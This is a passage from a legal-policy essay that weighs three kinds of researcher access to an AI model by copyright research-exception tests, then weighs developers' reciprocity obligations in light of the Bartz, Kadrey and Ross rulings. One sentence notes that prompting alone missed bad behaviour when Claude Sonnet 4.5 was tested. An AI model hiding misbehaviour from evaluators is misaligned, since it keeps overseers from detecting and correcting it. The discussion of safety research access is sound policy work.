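- **Request C** is to receive a copy of the weights.

Copyright probably doesn't cover the weights. For comparison, suppose that it does and that the usual conditions of research exceptions apply to the whole model.

### Who is asking and why

The team passes the researcher test for all three requests because it works at a non-profit university, and no company controls it or gets its results first. The test exists to stop companies from using universities as a front. With AI, a rival might use the team to look inside the model, and the developer might try to influence what the team reports. Under Request B, the developer would probably see some results early because the experiments run on its machines, so the developer should have no say in what the team studies.

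The test may be stricter than necessary for Request A. Anybody can buy an account, and a journalist who finds a fault that way has not learned any secrets. The test is too weak for Request C, because a university post is no evidence that someone can guard a file that foreign intelligence services may want.

Requests A and B also pass the purpose test, since the team wants to learn how the model behaves and has no plans to sell a chatbot. A legislature could base the wording of this condition for AI on Japan's exception for uses that do not aim at enjoying a work. Under that wording, a researcher could run the model to study its answers, but not to get the benefit a paying customer gets from them.

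Request C would pass the purpose test only if the team reserved its copy of the model for experiments. The university could instead use the copy for everyday office work and stop paying for the service.

### Lawful access

Request A passes because the team has an ordinary account, but Requests B and C fail because such an account gives no access to activations or weights.

One reason for the lawful-access condition is that researchers should pay for a work as other readers do. A fee for access to the model could serve the same purpose. Another reason is that an exception should not make it legal to use stolen copies, which applies at least as strongly to leaked weights as to pirated books.

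The condition also leaves an owner free to keep a work private. Compelled access takes that freedom away, so a legislature could not use this reason to justify an access law. It would have to show that something else outweighs the loss of that freedom.

### How much access, and at what cost

Request A passes the necessity test because the team cannot test the product without sending it prompts. Request B passes for this question because prompting alone can miss the bad behaviour, as it did when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Request B would probably fail if the team only wanted to measure political bias, which prompting can reveal.

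Request C fails if the company offers good remote access, because the team could do all its planned experiments that way. The best argument for a copy is that somebody may need to repeat the work after the company withdraws the model. A duty to keep old models available on a secure server would meet that need.

There is more reason to insist on necessity for model access than for copying under copyright exceptions. A university that copies more articles than it needs may cost the publisher nothing, but each further level of access to a model takes up more of the company's staff time and can expose more of its secrets.

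Request A passes the market harm test. A bad test result may drive customers away, but copyright law addresses uses that replace the work. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025), a case about training AI on books, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that the key question is whether allowing "that sort of conduct" would substantially diminish the market for the original. If every university tested chatbots, people who wanted a chatbot would still have to get one from a developer.

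The result for Request B depends on whether someone pays for the computing and whether the team keeps valuable methods confidential. Request C fails for a model that is still on sale. If every qualified university had a copy, a leak would become much more likely, and after a leak anyone with enough computers could offer the same product.

The answer could differ for a model the company has retired. The market harm would be smaller, and the team would have more use for its own copy if the company no longer ran the model. But old weights can still reveal trade secrets, and a retired model may still be dangerous.

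### Safeguards and contract terms

Request A passes the safeguards test if the team reports dangerous flaws to the company before publishing them. Whether Request B passes depends on the controls around the server. Request C fails for most universities, because the precautions they take with their own confidential data would not keep out a determined state.

The reason for requiring safeguards also applies to AI model access, but copyright's test is too narrow because it protects only the owner. An access law would need an additional condition about harm to the public.

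The override rule matters most for Request A, because the company's terms may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards. A rule like those in the European and British mining exceptions would make such a term unenforceable, but American fair use has no such rule.

Even if the term is unenforceable, the company could close the team's account without suing anyone. An effective override rule would therefore have to stop the company from closing an account because of the research. That duty would be modest, since the company would only have to keep serving a customer it has already accepted.

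Requests B and C fail because the company keeps the weights on its own machines. The team would still have no access to them if the company deleted every restriction on research from its contract terms.

### The result

| Test | A: public service | B: remote white-box access | C: copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Purpose | Pass | Pass | Depends on whether the copy is only for experiments |
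| Lawful access | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Necessity | Pass | Pass for this question | Fail if remote access is good enough |
| Market harm | Pass | Depends on payment and confidentiality | Fail while the model is on sale |
| Safeguards | Pass, with advance warning of dangerous flaws | Depends on the server's controls | Fail at most universities |
| Override | Depends on the country | Fail, because contracts are not the barrier | Fail, because contracts are not the barrier |

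Request A looks like an ordinary research exception. The team can already use the service, and it needs protection from contract terms and account closures.

Request B fails only the lawful-access and override tests, both of which are written for researchers who can already reach the work. If a legislature required the company to give the team access, the request would no longer fail either test, and the remaining conditions could govern what the team does with that access.

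Request C would fail on necessity, market harm and safeguards even if there were a duty to provide access. Someone who firmly believes that outsiders should study proprietary models could still accept the copyright-based reasons for refusing to hand out copies.

### Three uses of the analogy

People who compare AI access with research exceptions may be making any of three claims, and each requires different proof.

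The most literal argument is that copyright law already permits the research. The team would have to prove that copyright covers something it needs to copy, that an exception allows the copying, and that copyright is what prevents the research. Only Request A comes close to meeting these tests, and supporters of the American exemption failed to prove the last point in 2024. The team needs an exception for the weights only if copyright covers them, and most mining exceptions require lawful access, which the team lacks. Japan's exception does not state that condition, but it does not oblige a company to provide anything.

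Research exceptions rest on public-interest reasons: the research produces new knowledge, it does not compete with the product, and an owner should not have a veto over it. These are good reasons for allowing the research, but they are not enough to support the more ambitious claim that the team needs, which is that the law should require the owner to give access. Similarly, the public benefits when historians sketch old houses, which is a good reason to let them draw from the street but not enough to make the residents let them in. A fire inspector has a stronger case for entering, because a fire could spread to the neighbours.

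To justify Request B in this way, advocates would need evidence that the model could seriously harm people, that outsiders would find faults the company misses or hides, and that voluntary access is not enough. The reasons for copyright's research exceptions help show that the research is worth having, but the danger to other people is a better reason for making a company bear the burden of providing access.

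The most modest claim is that copyright offers a useful list of conditions for a separate access law. The legislature would already have decided, for other reasons, that companies must give access to their models, and would need to settle only who qualifies and on what terms. It would have to show that each condition still works when the owner objects. The European Union's law on platform data already borrows some conditions in this way.

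The list would still have gaps besides public safety. A publisher usually doesn't have to do anything while a university mines its articles, so copyright exceptions rarely need rules on who pays for the owner's staff or who settles a dispute during an experiment. A law on AI models would need rules on both, and a definition of the models it covers.

### The reciprocity argument

Advocates of access can also point to the developers' own conduct. AI companies have copied other people's works without permission to train their models, and they defend this as transformative fair use. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), published by the technology trade association CCIA, takes the same position. If developers may learn from other people's work without asking, it seems fair that they should accept study of their own work. Developers also owe something to universities, where researchers first showed that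 training on larger and more varied datasets improved AI models.

The defendants in the combined copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York rely partly on reverse-engineering cases, according to the Copyright Alliance (2026), which filed a brief supporting the copyright owners. The alliance says those cases are different from AI training. But a company that cites them will find it harder to object in principle to researchers studying how its own software works.

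#### What the courts have decided

Two rulings from June 2025 are central to the dispute. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the company's use of their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. Its staff called the collection a "research library".

In the same court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup found that using the books for training was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He also found it fair to scan the purchased books, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with more convenient digital ones, but he did not find it fair to keep pirated books in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and a federal judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic’s $1.5B Settlement of Copyright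 Lawsuit* (2026)).

Chhabria decided *Kadrey* two days after Alsup's order. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria also found the training to be fair use, but only because the authors had "made the wrong arguments". He thought their strongest argument was that AI could flood the market with similar books, but they had presented no evidence for it. He also thought training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

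The judges also differed over piracy. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), from the lawsuit-tracking website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes Alsup's remark that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even when a transformative use follows, though he did not rest his decision on that rule. Bruni's *Training on Trial* explains that Chhabria did not treat the source of the books as decisive. A research team that used leaked weights could face the same uncertainty. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs wanted an appeals court to resolve the conflict, but in July 2026 Chhabria made them wait until the issue could be appealed together with other cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

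The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the company that did the training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, which a contractor had prepared using thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's rival service. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of points of law. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross's system retrieved passages from existing judgments and did not generate text, so the decision leaves open much of the argument about chatbots.

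#### How far reciprocity goes

These rulings give the reciprocity argument some force for Request A. The results in *Bartz* and *Ross* fit a distinction between learning from a work and using it to build a direct competitor. The university team wants to learn from the chatbot, whereas a rival that trained its own chatbot on the answers would look more like the defendant in *Ross*. A developer could therefore allow safety testing and still forbid distillation without contradicting itself.

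Reciprocity also weakens the objection that Request B, by creating a free right of access, would destroy a market for research access that a developer might one day want to sell. Chhabria held that the authors were not entitled to the market for licensing their books as training data. Alsup likewise said that such a market "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", in a passage quoted by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. A developer that benefits from that reasoning cannot easily claim a market for access to its own work. The Copyright Alliance disputes the reasoning and argues that robust markets for training licences already exist.

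Developers may also want researchers to prove that they cannot do their work without access. Judge Alsup found Anthropic's training fair even though he thought the company could have trained its models without any books, at greater expense. There is still a case for asking more of researchers, because giving them access can take up a developer's staff time and make its unreleased models easier to steal, while training on a published novel doesn't burden the novelist in these ways.

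The main reply to the reciprocity argument is that freedom to use released works does not create a duty to open unreleased ones. The authors had published their books, so Anthropic could buy them, but nobody made Andrea Bartz hand over her drafts or notebooks. A researcher can likewise buy an account and study the model's answers, which is Request A. Developers can consistently defend training on published books and refuse Requests B and C.

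Advocates could answer that part of what the developer keeps private is other people's published work. Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that Anthropic's models had memorised books almost word for word. The authors did not allege that Claude had given such copies to users, and software filtered its answers. Memorisation may give authors a reason to demand to inspect what a model has memorised, but it gives little support to a team studying how a model reacts to tests. It also makes Request C harder, because the team would receive any memorised books without the filters.

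A legislature could still base a bargain on reciprocity, giving developers secure permission to train on protected works if they accept outside research. White's proposal to withdraw data-mining exceptions from companies that refuse access is similar. The exchange would be lopsided, though, because authors would supply the works and safety researchers would get the access. Bruni worries that AI training takes value from creative works without restoring the incentive to produce more of them. Opening models to safety researchers would not restore that incentive either.

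In the United States, the value of such a bargain depends on the pending lawsuits. If courts decide that training is already fair use, permission to train gives developers nothing new, and they could object as the small publisher Valancourt did when the government demanded free copies of its books. If they decide that training is usually not fair use, the permission would be very valuable to developers, and Congress could reasonably ask for research access in return. Authors would then bear much of the cost, unless the law also made developers pay them.
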